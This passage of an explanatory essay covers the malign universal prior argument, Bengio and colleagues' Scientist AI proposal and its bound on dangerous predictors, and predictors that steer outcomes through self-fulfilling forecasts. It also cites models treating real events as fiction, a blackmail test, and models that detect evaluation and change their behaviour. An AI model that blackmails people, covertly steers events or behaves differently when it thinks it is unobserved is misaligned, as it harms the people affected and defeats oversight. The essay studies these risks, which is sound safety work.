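1. Some short programs compute entire universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them.
2. Those beings might discover how simple their universe is, and realise that someone elsewhere could be using programs like theirs to make predictions.
3. They could find the part of their universe that such a predictor would read as the program's output, and make it match the predictor's data.
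4. When an important decision depended on the next prediction, they could change the output to suit themselves.

Until the last step, their program fits the data as well as the true explanation does, so only the prior can separate the two. Suppose the data comes from a camera. The true explanation has to specify the laws of physics and then locate this camera in the universe, which might take many bits. The strategists can put their output somewhere easy to specify, and can concentrate on cameras whose data matters to somebody.

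If the honest explanation takes 500 bits, the strategists' explanation gets 1,024 (2¹⁰) times its weight at 490 bits, but only 1/1,024 of its weight at 510. Nobody knows the real lengths, and small differences in them can reverse the conclusion, so the argument is better evidence that a weakness is possible than that it is probable.

The strategists need not be cruel. They might influence predictions because they want people to flourish in other universes too. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* describes our own civilisation in their position. We spread through the universe and discover that our physics is extremely simple in some model of computation. Like Moriarty, we come to believe that we are imagined, in our case by someone thinking about the universal prior.

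Sceptics have also objected that the strategists would have to understand the predictor well enough to control it, while using much less computing power than it does. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, started a discussion of this problem. One participant replied that such gaps in computing power are common, because some methods of solving a problem are far more efficient than others, but accepted that the strategists would need a more efficient method than the predictor that contains them.

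*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) describes another doubt. If the ideal method concludes that it may be in a simulation whose owners will interfere, perhaps it is reasoning correctly and not under attack, and people should worry about the same thing. Wyeth has since partly changed his mind.

No real system considers every program, so the argument applies to neural networks only if they search widely for simple explanations of their data. Hubinger and colleagues think the result depends on how a predictor represents the source of its data. If it represents the data as coming from particular physical sources, such as real websites, a copy in someone else's simulation is irrelevant, but if it allows for any source, the simulation is a possible one. They doubt that careful prompting could fix this, since anything in a prompt could also appear in the simulation.

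The agents in these arguments differ in where they are supposed to exist:

| Agent | Where it would exist | Source of its goals |
|---|---|---|
| Doyle's Moriarty | A storyworld | Doyle |
| An AI assistant as a character | A conversation, though its actions can be actual | Training text and developers |
| A hostile AI that a predictor takes for an author | The actual world, or a version of it | Its own history, which the predictor estimates |
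| Strategists in a short program | A universe that produces the predictor's data | Their own history |

Everyone can follow Moriarty's reasoning while agreeing that he doesn't exist. The last two agents, however, are hypotheses about the actual source of some data, and those hypotheses might be true. Labelling novels as fiction therefore doesn't protect against these two agents.

### Predicting without taking part

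One reply to all these worries is that predicting an agent is different from being one. A chess commentator can predict White's next move without wanting White to win. Bengio and colleagues rely on this distinction in their Scientist AI proposal. Their predictor would estimate what a deceiver was likely to do, without choosing its own answers based on the effects they would have.

The distinction weakens when a prediction is also an action. If one program predicts a saboteur's next command and another runs whatever the first predicts, the result is sabotage. A good predictor also needs to do some planning because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, it has to select which parts of the world to analyze. Planning an analysis is much narrower than planning to change the world, but developers would have to make sure that the planning stayed that narrow.

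An author's purpose can also limit a character. Doyle invented Moriarty to kill off Holmes, so Moriarty had to be Holmes's equal and had to die with him, as far as readers then knew. Lane needed the crew to get the ship back before the episode ended. Neither Moriarty could escape those requirements, however clever he was. The holodeck computer had only La Forge's request to guide it, which set no limit on how Moriarty could win. A pure predictor has no purpose of its own that would limit a character, so it restrains its characters only as much as the author it is predicting would.

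A third reply is to let the system output only probabilities. It could then report a probability of 0.8 that Moriarty would take a hostage without taking one itself. But these probabilities can also influence events. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model predicts that a share price will fall, investors sell because of the prediction, and the price falls.

Bengio and colleagues analyse a simpler case, in which a counter moves one step up or down each turn. Within certain limits, its chance of moving up equals whatever probability the predictor outputs. Suppose the predictor outputs 3/4 when the counter is below 10, 1/4 when it is above 10, and 1/2 when it is at 10. Each of these probabilities is correct, and together they keep the counter near 10, so a predictor can steer the counter while remaining accurate.

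Their proposal guards against this by requiring training to treat equally probable futures alike. If the situation looks the same with up and down exchanged, a predictor with that symmetry can't favour 10 over −10. It could still hold the counter near 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which the paper leaves open. When several predictions would each come true if made, an ordinary program outside the predictor chooses among them by rules that people can inspect.

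### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training might still produce a predictor that causes harm by accident, and Bengio and colleagues try to bound the probability of this. They express the probability of harm in log-odds, where an event of probability p has log-odds of ln(p / (1 − p)). Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.002 adds about 0.69 to its log-odds. They count a predictor as dangerous if using it, with its safety check in place, raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that never answers.

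They then group predictors by how far their answers are, overall, from the honest posterior, the answer that the prior and the data actually support. The bound is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. If C were 10¹², the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing.

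The proof is short, but it is hard to show that the two numbers are small. Neither can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar scores, which would refute a claim that R is small if they found many, but would not prove it if they found none.

To suggest how small R might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrong safety judgments for each user, or 10,000 in all. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the bound does not assume independence.

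A hidden strategist would make the errors depend on one another. The innkeeper's single goal explained the lie, the missing timetable and the broken telephone. Similarly, one false belief about a hidden agent who controls events could produce thousands of coordinated mistakes, so their number alone doesn't make them improbable.

This could happen in two ways, which the paper treats differently. In one, the trained predictor gives the strategist more weight than the evidence supports. Bengio and colleagues count this among the rare patterns of error that their bound covers. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world, and so does not directly push it toward that pattern.

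In the other case, the honest posterior gives the strategist a lot of weight. The bound can't help here, because the honest posterior is both the predictor's target and the paper's standard for measuring danger. Bengio and colleagues assume that the prior is neutral and that the honest posterior, combined with the safety check, would be safe. Their example of a neutral prior is one that favours short descriptions, and they expect few short descriptions to contain the machinery for a difficult, harmful plan.

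Christiano argues against that expectation. The two priors are not identical, but both give more weight to shorter explanations, and this gives his strategists their advantage. Recording the source and date of every claim wouldn't remove the strategists, since a program that imitated the data could imitate the sources and dates too. The bound is therefore more useful against accidents of training than against a prior that gives more weight to the wrong explanation from the start.

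### Taking the actual for pretend

The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard told of a theatre where a fire broke out backstage. A clown came out to warn the audience, who took it for a joke and applauded. When he repeated the warning, they cheered louder. The audience mistook a true warning for part of the show, whereas readers who believe a planted error accept something that is false in the actual world.

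Language models can make the same mistake. Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often accepted an article with an earlier date but rejected it with a date after 2022, even when nothing else in the article indicated the year. The pattern was erratic, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The researchers tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

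That model is old, but the problem remains for any system whose training data stops at some date. It will eventually process true reports of later events, and these may look invented. Surprising evidence has a similar effect. A predictor might classify a very unlikely document as a test prompt, or a video with slightly wrong physics as part of an animated film. Additional evidence can help, such as a reliable date and web address or reports from several independent sources.

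Mistaking a real situation for fiction matters most when a system can act. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the engineer did not exist, so a model that treated the scene as fiction was correct. But a real company's emails could look much the same, and threatening a real engineer would be blackmail. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models can detect when researchers are evaluating them and change their behaviour. If a model acts less carefully when it predicts no real consequences, one wrong prediction can lead it to cause harm, even without a goal of harming anyone.

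A character can't always tell whether they are in a simulation. At the end of the 1993 episode, Picard's crew trap Moriarty in a simulation that he believes is the real world. One of them, Reginald Barclay, then nervously tells the computer to end the program, in case he is in a simulation himself. Nothing happens, but that doesn't prove he is in the real world, because a simulation could be designed to ignore his command.

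When a system can't be sure, the cost of each mistake matters as well as the probability. Suppose an AI agent receives an order to delete a company's customer records and is 99% sure that the company belongs to an exercise. Completing the exercise is worth 1 unit, and deleting real records costs 1,000. The expected value of obeying is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01.

The agent should refuse or ask, even though it is probably right that this is an exercise. With these figures, it should obey only if the chance that the records are real is below about 0.1%. A note in the prompt saying that everything is pretend can't justify that much confidence by itself, because anyone who wanted the real records deleted could write the same note. The people who set exercises can do more by cutting the exercises off from real systems, so that a wrong guess can't damage anything real.
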